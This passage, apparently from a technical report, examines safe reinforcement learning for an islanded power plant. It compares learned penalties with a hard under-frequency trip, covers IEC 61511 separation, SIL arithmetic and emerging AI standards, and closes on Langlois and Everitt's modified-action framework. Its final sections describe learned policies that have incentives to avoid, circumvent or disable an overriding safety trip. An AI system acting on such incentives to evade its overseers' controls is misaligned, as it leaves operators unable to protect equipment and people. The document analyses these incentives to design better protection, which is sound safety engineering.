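$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right)$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the violation measured in the latest batch of training runs and $\eta$ is a step size. Control engineers will recognise this as integral control, which tends to overshoot. The price climbs for as long as the policy is unsafe, so by the time the policy has improved, the price is too high and the policy becomes overcautious. The price then falls until violations return.

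*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised challenge, even with a single multiplier. Researchers have borrowed several remedies from control theory and optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who added proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. This method reduced oscillation, though only in simulation.

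Augmented Lagrangian methods instead add a quadratic penalty that takes effect shortly before the policy reaches the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), they improve on a pure penalty because they preserve the solution of the original constrained problem. But in deep reinforcement learning they can make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate, so they often need careful tuning for each task.

None of these updates can make up for events missing from the data. Suppose the designer allows turbine damage at a rate of one in a million hours, and the current policy causes it at ten in a million. A batch of 10,000 simulated hours has a 90% chance of containing no damage, so the algorithm would usually lower the penalty for damage even though the policy causes it at ten times the allowed rate.

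*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a learned penalty with an override. The study trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small quadrotor drone while acting as seldom as possible. In one version, a fixed backup controller took over whenever a prediction of the next state crossed a limit, while in the other the same prediction triggered only a Lagrangian penalty. The override version had no hard violations by construction. Even at its best point in training, the penalty version had a violation rate of up to 35.4% on the drone, and the rate rose to 59% by the end. The penalised policies also did worse at their main task, leaving 21% to 52% less time between actions.

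The result did not hold on a more complex drone model with a different learning algorithm, where the Lagrangian version also had no violations. A learned penalty can therefore work well, but the researchers found by testing that its success depended on the algorithm and the machine.

### Any finite price can be worth paying

Even perfect training would not make a penalty equivalent to a trip. Suppose that on a quiet night the plant can save 50 dollars an hour by running one generator instead of two. This thinner reserve raises the chance of turbine damage from 1 to 10 in a million per hour. The extra risk is 9 in a million, so the saving outweighs any penalty smaller than

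$$\frac{50}{9 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 5.6 \text{ million dollars}$$

With a penalty of 5 million dollars, an optimal policy would run a single generator every quiet night, not through any malfunction but because doing so maximizes the reward.

The designer could set a higher penalty, but the break-even point changes with fuel prices and with how well training has captured the risk. If fuel becomes more expensive and the saving rises to 200 dollars an hour, the penalty must exceed 22 million dollars. If the saving stays at its original level but the learned values reflect an increase in risk of only 1 in a million per hour, the penalty must exceed 50 million dollars to change the policy's choice.

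A penalty high enough for every case makes learning harder. Even a penalty of 5.6 million dollars is 400 million times what the plant saves in one second. The learning algorithm has to estimate both amounts from the same stream of rewards, in which the saving appears every second and the penalty almost never appears.

A penalty equal to the full cost of the damage would produce the right behaviour, including the right amount of risk, if someone knew the full cost and the policy estimated the risk correctly. The relay can be set without either, because its setting comes from how long the turbine can survive at low frequency.

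### Damage that comes late

Discounting weakens the penalty further when the saving comes first and the risk later. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-second steps, a penalty ten minutes ahead counts for $0.99^{600}$, or 0.24%, of its full value. Suppose the policy shuts down a generator at 5:50 in the morning, and before it can come back online, the large motors of the day shift start at 6:00. The fuel saving counts almost in full at first, but a penalty of 5.6 million dollars at 6:00 counts for about 13,000 dollars at 5:50.

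When the saving and the risk arrive together, discounting shrinks both equally and the break-even point does not move. With blade fatigue, the policy saves fuel today by tolerating low frequency, but the blade may crack months later, and discounting would shrink a penalty that far off to almost nothing.

A discount factor closer to 1 helps with shorter delays. At 0.9999, a penalty an hour ahead keeps 70% of its value, but a penalty a day ahead keeps less than 0.02%. Longer horizons also make learning noisier, because each estimate sums the effects of many more uncertain steps.

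### Three million hours

If damage occurs at random at a constant rate $p$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-pT}$. To rule out a rate of one in a million hours or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be no higher than 5%, so

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million hours}$$

One plant would need to run for about 340 years without a single event, and strictly, the count would have to restart whenever the policy was retrained. Even the learned controller at Yokkaichi, which has been in routine production for more than four years, has only about 35,000 hours of operation. If no serious events occurred in that time, the record would rule out event rates above roughly one in 12,000 hours.

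Simulation can supply the hours faster, but no amount of simulated time will include events that nobody thought to model.

A hard override lets engineers test the policy and the trip separately. Suppose the policy lets the frequency fall to the trip threshold at most once in 10,000 hours, and the trip fails at most once in every 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the turbine goes unprotected at most once in a million hours. Engineers could support the first figure, at 95% confidence, with about 30,000 hours in which the frequency never falls to the threshold, and the second with about 300 successful tests of the trip. They can run those tests at any time by feeding a low-frequency signal into the relay.

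### Errors in the reward

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reward describes what the owner wants, but the plant's reward does this badly at low frequency. Its deviation term grows with the square of the distance from 60 Hz, so the penalty for a second at 57.5 Hz is 6.25 times the penalty for a second at 59.0 Hz. According to the 1974 turbine limits, the second at 57.5 Hz uses up about 240 times as much of the blades' life. A policy trained on this reward could accept a short, deep dip to avoid a longer, shallow one, even though the deep dip does far more harm.

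The designer could correct this error by adding the blades' life fraction to the reward. But the reward may contain other errors, and a policy's high score would not reveal them. The relay limits the damage from these errors because its setting does not come from the reward.

The relay's rule also stays the same in conditions that training seldom covered. This makes it crude, but it lets the relay respond to a fall in frequency even if nobody foresaw the cause.

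A fixed rule is also much easier to audit. An inspector can read the threshold and delay from the relay, inject a signal at 57.4 Hz and time the breaker. With a penalty of 20 million dollars in the reward instead, the inspector couldn't tell from that figure what the policy will do, and would have to test it across the plant's whole operating range. The inspector would have to repeat those tests after any change to the penalty and retraining.

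### The case for learned protection

Being fixed is both a strength and a weakness in a rule, because the network around it changes. At H = 4 seconds, the example plant's load shedding saves the site, but at H = 1 second the same relays and settings fail to save it. In *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, Justin and Paternain (2024) argue that shedding load in preset blocks inevitably removes too much or too little, because the blocks aren't adjusted to the size of the disturbance. A fixed scheme may also disconnect consumers far from the disturbance and overload the lines in between.

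Researchers trained a policy to shed load on a simulated network with 68 nodes and 16 generators. At each step, it could disconnect 5% of the load at any of the seven largest load points, up to four times. An operating condition counted as safe if the frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz after every fault on a list. Checking this by simulation made training take 125 hours, so they trained a classifier to predict whether a condition was safe, which cut the time to about 50 minutes.

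The reward was the negative of the load shed, plus a bonus of $\lambda$ for reaching a safe condition. This was treated as a constrained problem, but $\lambda$ was set to several fixed values instead of being adjusted by the algorithm. The table gives the share of 100 initially unsafe conditions that the trained policy made safe, averaged over five training runs.

| Bonus $\lambda$ | Safe, by the classifier | Safe, by full simulation | Relative amount of load shed |
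|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 55.5% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 77.4% | 78.6% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 88.5% | 89.6% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 0.63 |

Raising the penalty for failure, $\lambda$, changed the policy, but each improvement required a larger increase than the last. Doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 raised the share of safe conditions by less than four percentage points, and about 8% remained unsafe. Justin and Paternain had set the required share of safe outcomes below 100% because they thought requiring complete safety might be too ambitious. They claim in their abstract to outperform conventional load shedding, but their detailed results compare learned versions with each other. Those results do not show how much a good fixed scheme would lose.

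Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, went further and trained the protective device itself. Their policy uses voltages and currents from a simulated medium-voltage grid to choose between waiting and disconnecting one of 15 line segments. It protects against short circuits and other line faults, not low frequency. They trained it offline on recorded simulations, and its trips did not change what happened next in the recordings. A correct trip added 5 points to the reward and a wrong one subtracted 100.

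The first trip by the policy's main version disconnected the right line in 98.13% of the 214 test cases with a fault, usually within about a tenth of a millisecond of the fault. But it also tripped a healthy line in eight of the 11 cases without a fault, such as ordinary switching. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the false-trip rate runs from 43% to 90%.

This was hard to predict from its score for individual decisions, because it wrongly chose to trip at only about 2% of the moments tested before faults and in cases without one. But a protective device makes thousands of decisions a second, and one wrong trip is enough to disconnect a line. The most cautious version made false trips in four of the 11 cases without a fault, but it failed to trip at all in 13 of the 214 faults.

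Oelhaf and colleagues also changed the penalty for false trips from 100 points to 10 and then to 200, and the resulting policies made identical decisions. The sampled training data contained no trips before a fault or in cases without a fault, so the algorithm never applied the penalty. An auditor who read the reward would have seen a large penalty for false trips and had no reason to suspect that it had no effect.

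Neither study supports replacing the generator's trip. Learning could help decide how much load to shed, because an error there would cut off some consumers but leave the turbine protected. Settings can also adapt without learning. For example, a rule could shed load at 59.3 Hz instead of 59.0 Hz whenever stored energy falls below 200 megajoules. This rule would respond to changes in inertia, and an inspector could still check it in full.

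### A chance constraint on a nuclear plant

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) tried to bring a stronger guarantee into training. They simulated a 320 MW nuclear plant cooled by molten salt that had to follow changes in the power requested by the grid. The policy could depart from the requested power to keep two temperatures in the plant's secondary circuit within limits that reduce wear from heating and cooling. These limits are separate from the reactor's emergency limits.

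Sun and colleagues wanted to impose a chance constraint, which requires a high probability that the plant stays within its limits for an entire run. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so they instead limited the expected number of violating steps, which training can estimate and which is never less than the chance of at least one violation. They then replaced this expected number with a discounted version. For their runs of 2,250 steps, the replacement is valid only if the discount factor is at least about 0.9974, because a lower factor would give late violations too little weight.

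In one study, each temperature limit had its own multiplier, which rose whenever the policy broke the limit and never fell. This stopped the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour, at the risk of making it more cautious than necessary. Learning the multipliers clearly helped. In 30 test runs, the policy was outside its limits 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.33% for the best fixed multipliers and 37% for the worst.

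That is still not the guarantee in the formula. A violation rate of 0.15% over 2,250 steps averages more than three violating steps per run, and the bound limits the chance of a violation only when that average is below one. The violations may have come from just a few runs, but the published averages do not show whether they did.

The larger problem appeared when Sun and colleagues applied the policy to the detailed simulator. They had trained it on a simplified model because one run on the detailed simulator takes days of computing. The policy followed the requested power well until a temperature approached its limit. Then its actions began to oscillate and made other parts of the plant unstable, even though the researchers had restricted how fast it could change its output. They suspect that the simplified model, which they had built from smooth changes in load, missed how sharply the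 reactor responds to abrupt ones. The constraint therefore failed to carry over near the limit, where it mattered most. Their design places conventional controllers between the policy and the equipment, partly so that the policy's commands can be overridden.

### A policy trained without the limit

A serious objection to leaving the trip out of the reward is that the policy may hit the frequency limit repeatedly if nothing in training discourages low frequency or thin reserves. Each trip could black out the site and would give staff more reason to bypass the relay. The present reward even favors tripping in one respect, because a tripped generator burns no fuel.

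Including the exact limit in training does not fully solve this. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to make wind turbines support the frequency of a small power grid. The networks learned by imitating an optimal controller that kept the frequency above 59.5 Hz with as little effort as possible. In a detailed simulation of a 0.75 MW power shortage, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without this support and to about 59.5 Hz with it. Minimizing effort left the lowest point of each dip close to the limit, and in tests on a simpler model, small prediction errors took some dips slightly below it. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a more conservative limit to allow for such errors.

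Penalties for hitting a limit do not always keep a policy away from it. Haroon and colleagues deducted 100 points for every override and 1,000 for a failure that ended the run. One widely used learning algorithm still did poorly on the pendulum at every setting, either acting as often as it could or repeatedly triggering the override. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the large penalties, which algorithms that store and reuse old experience can learn from more easily.

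A better approach is to give the reward a margin cost, a charge that starts well before the trip threshold, and leave the guarantee to the gate. On the example plant, the charge should apply to low stored energy, which a frequency measurement does not reveal. With $E_t$ as the stored energy of the running machines in megajoules, the reward could be

$$r_t = -c_t - w\,(f_t - 60)^2 - m\,\max(0,\; 200 - E_t)$$

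With a single generator running, the plant is 100 megajoules short of the target. To cancel the saving of 50 dollars an hour, $m$ must exceed 50 cents an hour for each missing megajoule. Unlike a penalty for turbine damage, this charge is small and applies every second the reserve is below the target, so the policy can learn from it even if the rare accident never occurs. The designer should add a charge for load the plant fails to supply, so that the reward no longer counts a blackout as a saving.

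A Lagrange multiplier would also be useful here. The designer could set a limit on the average energy shortfall and let the algorithm find $m$. An average is acceptable because a brief shortfall does no damage in itself, and the algorithm can measure the average accurately in every batch.

The value of $m$ may still be wrong. If it is too high, the plant burns extra fuel, and if it is too low, the frequency reaches the trip threshold more often. Both errors show up in the plant's records, and the designer can correct them at the next retraining without changing the trip's threshold or delay.

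## Separating the trip from the controller

The estimate of one unprotected event in a million hours comes from multiplying the policy's failure rate by the trip's. This calculation is valid only if no single fault can disable both. Process-safety standards therefore require a plant's safety system to be independent of its control system. Giving the trip its own relay provides only part of that independence, because the relay and the policy may still share a sensor, a power supply or an engineer's laptop. Even if the equipment is completely separate, the policy still affects how often the plant needs the trip.

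### The independence rule

The main standard for process plants is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies the more general IEC 61508 to industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, and non-nuclear power generation. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), replaced a 2003 edition and was amended in 2017. IEC (2026) still sells the amended text as part of the current series.

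The standard is mainly about protecting people and the environment, but companies may also apply it to equipment. An under-frequency trip usually protects equipment, so following the standard may be the owner's choice, unless a broken turbine blade could injure someone.

IEC 61511 distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which brings it to a safe state or keeps it there. The safety system includes every device in the chain from the sensor to the part that acts on the plant. On the example plant, the policy and the governors belong to the control system, while the relay, its voltage measurement and the breaker belong to the safety system.

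The safety system must be separate enough from the control system that the control system cannot compromise it, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The two systems may share a device whose failure would both make the trip necessary and disable it, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a British industry group's guide, lists five reasons to separate the safety system from the control system. Separation reduces the number of faults that affect both systems, leaves engineers free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to validate, protects it from unauthorised access, and reduces the analysis needed. The last reason matters most for a learned policy. If the policy ran on the relay's processor, the owner would have to show that a neural network could not disturb the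 trip, and show it again after every retraining. With separate equipment, an assessor can concentrate on the relay and assume that the policy may output anything.

### Going through the parts

Suppose the policy and the relay read the frequency from the same instrument, and it sticks at 60 Hz. As the real frequency falls, the policy does nothing and the relay doesn't trip, so a single fault has both created the need for the trip and disabled it. The relay should therefore have its own voltage transformer, which scales the generator's voltage down for measurement. The policy can still receive a copy of the relay's reading, and an alarm that compares the two readings would reveal a stuck instrument as soon as the frequency changed.

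The trip logic also needs its own hardware. A policy's software changes with every retraining, and a neural network that overruns its one-second step could delay anything else on the same processor. Nor should the relay use numbers the policy computes, such as an estimate of the plant's inertia.

The breaker is harder to separate because a generator normally has only one, which the trip and the controller must share, so designers duplicate the parts that trigger it. Many breakers have two trip coils, electromagnets that release the opening mechanism, and each can have its own wiring. If the breaker still sticks, another relay can open the neighbouring breakers after a fraction of a second. This disconnects more of the site but protects the turbine.

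The example plant's relays and breakers should have their own battery, as they normally do in power stations, separate from the large battery that supports the network. The worst case in the earlier calculation began when the large battery's converter shut down. If the relays drew power through that converter, the fault that started the fall in frequency would also switch off the protection. The policy should have no control over how the relay battery is charged.

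A network connection can undo this separation. If the relay accepts commands over the plant network, a fault or an intruder elsewhere on that network may be able to reach it. The relay has to send out readings and alarms but needs no input from the policy, so a one-way data link or a few hard-wired contacts are enough.

The engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to load programs and settings, is easy to overlook because the plant runs without it. If one workstation serves both the relay and the learned controller, someone updating the controller's policy could overwrite the relay's settings by mistake. Malware that arrived with the training software could also change them.

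### When part of the trip fails

Engineers can design a safety system so that losing power makes it trip. For example, a breaker can have a release coil that holds back a spring only while current flows, so a cut wire or blown fuse disconnects the generator. This protects the turbine, but a loose connection could black out the site.

Generator breakers more often use coils that need current to open the breaker. A loose wire then causes no false trip, but it leaves the turbine unprotected with no outward sign. The usual remedy is a supervision circuit, which passes a small current through the coil and raises an alarm if the current stops. The trip still doesn't work, but the staff know and can repair it or shut the generator down.

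The frequency measurement raises the same problem. Relays commonly block their under-frequency function when the voltage is very low, because they can't measure frequency reliably from a weak signal. A blown fuse in the measuring circuit therefore blocks the trip. If there are three relays and two must agree, the designer can count a relay that has lost its voltage as a vote to trip. Either of the other two can then trip the generator alone. With a single relay, the designer has to choose whether a loss of voltage raises an alarm or trips the generator immediately. An alarm is reasonable on the example plant if someone is always there to respond.

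### Priority, reset and access

The trip's command to open must override any command to close, and hardware can ensure this without relying on software to prioritize the commands. The simplest way is to wire the closing circuit through a contact that the trip opens, so a later command to close has no effect. Breakers also commonly have a trip-free mechanism, which lets them open even while a closing command is still present.

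A lockout relay, a mechanical device, can keep the trip latched. It stays in the tripped position, even if it loses power, until somebody turns a handle. Turning the handle should only permit the breaker to close, so that restarting the generator remains a separate decision.

Manual reset prolongs blackouts on an isolated site, because the power stays off until someone has walked to the panel and found out why the generator tripped. Letting the policy reset the latch would shorten each blackout, but the policy could then let the generator trip and reset it repeatedly, and each dip in frequency would use up more of the turbine's life.

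Settings need stricter control than the reset because anyone who can write to the relay can bypass the trip. Lowering the threshold from 57.5 to 50 Hz would disable the trip on this plant about as completely as cutting its wires. The IEC defines a bypass as any action that stops all or part of a safety system from working, including forcing an input from an engineering tool.

A sensible division would let operators reset the latch after a check. It would let protection engineers change settings, with the approval of a second person who works from the turbine maker's limits. The policy's developers, and any account their software uses, should be able to read the settings but not change them. The 2016 edition added requirements for managing changes and assessing security risks, and both apply to a threshold that someone could edit from a laptop.

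### Should the two systems be combined?

Many suppliers sell control and safety as one product. The 61508 Association distinguishes four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the control and safety systems share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation |
| Common | The unit that runs both sets of logic |

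In 2017, the association described air-gapped systems as a legacy concept and integrated ones as increasingly common, while common systems were still few.

Combining the trip and the controller in one system lets the owner buy one set of spare parts and train staff on one set of tools, and the system can run more checks on itself. Owners can also trust separation too much, because equipment from two suppliers probably has fewer faults in common, but perhaps nobody has checked. The maker of a combined system has to deal with common faults explicitly, usually by building different hardware or software into the two halves, and an outside body certifies the result.

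The objections to combining the control and safety systems are mostly about people and access. The same team may design, modify and maintain both, so one person's misunderstanding can end up in both. Closer integration also increases cyber risk. Engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems, and when both run in one unit, it is harder to show that a change to one has not affected the other.

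For a learned policy, those objections outweigh the savings. Retraining makes changes more frequent, and combining the controller with an under-frequency relay would save little because the relay is a small, standard device. The interfaced arrangement suits the example plant well, as long as the data link only carries readings out of the relay. It keeps the main practical benefit of integration, the ability to compare the two systems' measurements.

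### How often a separate trip fails

The IEC defines a dangerous failure as one that impedes or disables a safety action. The worst are hidden failures, such as a contact welded shut or a seized breaker mechanism, which nobody discovers until a test or until the plant needs the trip.

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures in the whole chain from sensor to breaker, and $T$ the time between tests. Assume that every test finds any hidden failure and that repair follows at once. At time $t$ after a test, the chance that the trip has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. The chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next. If a demand on the trip is equally likely at any moment, the average probability of failure on demand is

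$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one failure per million hours and yearly tests, the trip would fail on $10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 / 2 \approx 0.0044$ of demands, or roughly one in 230.

The standards sort such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that the plant needs no more than once a year is in low-demand mode, and its level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. If the plant needs it more often, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

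| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

At 0.0044, the trip falls in the range for SIL 2, but a level also requires evidence about how the designers built and checked the system, because the formula covers only random hardware failures. If an engineer entered the trip setting as 55.7 Hz instead of 57.5 Hz, the calculated figure would not change. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), accepts that the probability of such systematic failures cannot generally be quantified. It instead sets requirements for avoiding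 and controlling them. It also prohibits a target failure probability below $10^{-5}$ for a single low-demand system, however low the calculated probability is.

### Two trips and a common cause

The owner could duplicate the whole chain, with two breakers in series so that either could disconnect the generator. If the two chains failed independently, the average chance that both had failed would be $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.000026. This is more than the square of 0.0044 because both chains are most likely to have failed late in the test interval. The second chain would seem to make the trip about 170 times less likely to have failed.

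Common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several devices, remove most of this gain. The event might be a voltage surge, a hot cabinet or an error that one technician makes on both relays. If one dangerous failure in 20 disables both chains, these failures alone contribute $0.05 \times 0.0044$, or 0.00022. The total is then about 0.00024, so the second chain makes the trip only about 18 times less likely to fail. Duplicating the equipment again would hardly help, but using a different type of relay in another cabinet might, and so might having different people test the two chains. The IEC is adding requirements on common-cause failures to the hardware part of the new IEC 61508.

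### Testing the trip

A proof test checks for hidden failures. On the example plant, the best time for a proof test is during a planned shutdown. The staff reduce the generator's output almost to zero, feed a 57.4 Hz signal into the relay and time the breaker, which should open after 0.28 seconds. The signal enters after the voltage transformer, so they have to check the transformer separately by comparing the relay's normal reading with another instrument's.

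Opening the real breaker matters a great deal. Suppose 30% of dangerous failures are in the breaker and its coil, and the yearly test covers only the relay and its measurement, leaving the rest to an overhaul every ten years. The average probability of failure becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.0044 + 0.3 \times 0.044 \approx 0.016$$

which is nearly four times higher and only good enough for SIL 1. Ordinary shutdowns help, but only if they open the breaker through the coil that the trip uses.

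If staff test the trip while the generator is running, they may have to bypass it. Eight hours of bypass a year would add about 0.0009 to the trip's average probability of failure. Eight-hour bypasses every month would add 0.011, far more than the hidden failures that the tests are meant to find would add. IEC 61511 calls for a compensating measure during a bypass, meaning a planned and documented way of managing the risk, such as a second relay that stays in service.

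A calculated figure also needs support from experience. The earlier figure of about 300 successful tests, for a failure probability of 0.01 or better at 95% confidence, is the smallest $n$ that satisfies

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

The exact number is 299. If the plant needs the trip once in ten years, that many real events would take almost 3,000 years, so most of the evidence has to come from tests.

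Those tests must be spread out over time. Running 299 in one afternoon could reveal an intermittent fault or a wrong setting, but would provide little evidence of how often a relay stops working during the following year. Testing a group of identical trips once a year would provide better evidence. About 150 successes would then be enough, because each test comes at the end of the yearly interval, when the chance of finding a failure is twice the average over the year.

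### How a policy can spoil the calculation

At 0.1 demands a year and a failure probability of 0.0044, the turbine would run unprotected at damaging frequencies about $0.1 \times 0.0044 = 0.00044$ times a year, or roughly once every 2,300 years.

The rate of demands on the trip depends on the controller. Under IEC 61511, a designer may not assume that a control system built outside the standard causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. A learned policy may fail dangerously more often than that. Showing with 95% confidence that the demand rate is 0.1 a year or less would take 30 years of operation without a demand.

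Suppose instead that the policy relies on the trip ten times a year, perhaps because training penalized overrides only lightly. The simple product is now 0.044 accidents a year. This must be too high, because the trip fails only 0.0088 times a year and each hidden failure can cause at most one accident before the staff discover and repair it.

A better formula starts from the failures. They arise at rate $\lambda$, and each leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands come at random at rate $D$, the accident rate is

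$$A = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-DT}}{DT}\right)$$

When demands are rare, this reduces to the simple product, $D\lambda T/2$. When they are frequent, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches $\lambda$.

| Demands per year | Simple product, per year | Better estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00042 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0079 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0087 |

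At ten demands a year, the rate is already close to its ceiling of 0.0088, twenty times the original estimate. No part of the trip has changed, and the relay would still pass every test. But the change of policy has moved the function into high-demand mode, where a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours qualifies for only SIL 1, one safety integrity level lower than before.

Extra testing helps less when demands on the trip are more frequent. At 0.1 demands a year, moving from yearly to monthly tests cuts the accident rate almost twelvefold. At ten a year, it cuts the rate by less than a factor of three, because the next demand often arrives before the next test.

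The policy can also affect when demands occur. Suppose half of them fall in the hottest 5% of hours, because the policy runs the plant with little reserve on hot afternoons, and the trip is ten times as likely to fail in those hours as in the rest of the year. The trip's average probability of failure over the whole year could still be 0.0044, but its average over demands would be about 0.017. IEC calls failures dependent when the probability that they occur together is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. Separate wiring does not prevent this, because the plant connects the policy and the trip.

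The owner should count demands on the trip and compare the total with the assumed rate. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more trips in the first year would be about one in 200. Two trips in that year would therefore be good reason to switch to the conventional controller and find out what the learned policy was doing. The count should include events in which load shedding stopped the frequency from falling just before it reached the trip threshold, since they give earlier warning.

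### What the standards now cover on AI

For a long time, functional safety standards gave little guidance on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, was a first step. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using AI to design safety functions, and using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. The example plant belongs in the third category because a conventional trip protects equipment run by a learned policy.

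A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, still listed its version of Part 1 as a project in May. DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence*, describes a document for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 would not replace IEC 61511 on this plant.

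The third edition of IEC 61508 will address AI directly, but it isn't finished. Voting closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

The 2025 draft sorts software by technology class, a scheme that TR 5469 also uses. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other methods can compensate. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. The draft applies to Class I on its own and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A deep neural network acting as the trip would probably be Class II at best, so its designer would also have to meet TS 22440, which is still in preparation.

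Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, expected AI to become part of a safety function only in rare cases. Such a function would need steps that existing standards do not cover, including preparing the training data, watching for changes in the inputs and deciding when to retrain. A basic difficulty is that training implements a specification only indirectly. An engineer can enter 57.5 Hz into a relay, but a network has to learn the threshold from examples, and someone then has to check what it learned.

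They also describe an architecture, adapted from TR 5469, for cases where AI does make safety decisions. A supervisor compares the AI's outputs with a safe range, restricts them where possible, and otherwise switches to a simple backup without AI. Even in this design, the last resort is a fixed rule or a person. The EU's AI Act adds a further burden by classing AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk.

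Keeping the trip conventional avoids nearly all of this. The owner can assess the relay and breaker under IEC 61511 as it stands, without classifying the policy. However, the assessment requires an estimate of how often the policy will cause a demand on the trip, and for a newly trained policy that estimate is mostly a guess.

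## Training a policy that will be overridden

How often a learned policy causes a demand on the trip depends partly on what it learned from trips during training. Suppose the frequency in a simulated plant stays at 57.3 Hz while the policy proposes 18 MW for a generator, and the simulated relay opens the breaker. The training program can record the action for that second as the 18 MW the policy proposed or the 0 MW the plant executed. This choice can determine whether the trained policy keeps the frequency well above the threshold or acts as if the trip did not exist.

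### Proposed and executed actions

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the plant executes whatever the policy proposes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the standard model:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

An override can be described by a function that gives the probability that the plant executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. If nothing overrides the policy, this probability equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the policy proposes $a$. Once the trip's timer has run out, the probability is 1 for an output of 0 MW and 0 for any other output, whatever the policy proposes, so the state has to include the timer. The same function can describe a damaged actuator, or a supervisor who inspects a policy before letting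 it act.

A policy can respond to an override by keeping the plant out of the states where the override acts. Langlois and Everitt call the pressure to do this an adversarial state incentive. A policy can also change its proposals, or even its internal structure, so that the override does not trigger. They call the pressure to do that an adversarial policy incentive.

Only the state incentive matters for an under-frequency trip, because the relay responds to the measured frequency and not to the policy's proposed actions. Most of the behavior this incentive produces is hardly adversarial, since a policy that avoids the trip by keeping the frequency up is doing its job. The incentive becomes dangerous if some action can block the relay's frequency measurement or disable the relay, which is another reason the relay should accept no commands from the policy.

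### Three learning methods on one quiet night

Suppose the policy must choose between running one generator and running two for the next hour. Running one saves 50 dollars. To keep the numbers simple, assume an unrealistically high 1% chance that the battery fails during that hour and the frequency settles at 57.3 Hz. With two generators, the frequency never falls that far. If the breaker opens at 57.3 Hz, the site loses 10,000 dollars of production. If the generator stayed connected, the reward would include no loss, because it has no term for turbine damage. Ignoring discounting and the small charge for frequency deviation, running one generator is worth 50 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −50 dollars relative to running two, so the policy should run two.

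Q-learning, one of the oldest methods of reinforcement learning, updates its estimates by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the program stores executed actions. When the relay opens the breaker at 57.3 Hz, the program records that 0 MW led to a loss of 10,000 dollars. That is true, but it counts only against 0 MW. The estimate for 18 MW in the same state stays at zero, the loss the reward would record if the machine stayed connected. The rule then values the low-frequency state by its best action, so the state is worth zero too. Running one generator therefore appears to be worth the full 50 dollars, and the policy does it every quiet night. However many trips the data contain, they never affect the decision.

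Langlois and Everitt prove that, under any override, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if the override did not exist, provided that training includes every action in every state infinitely often.

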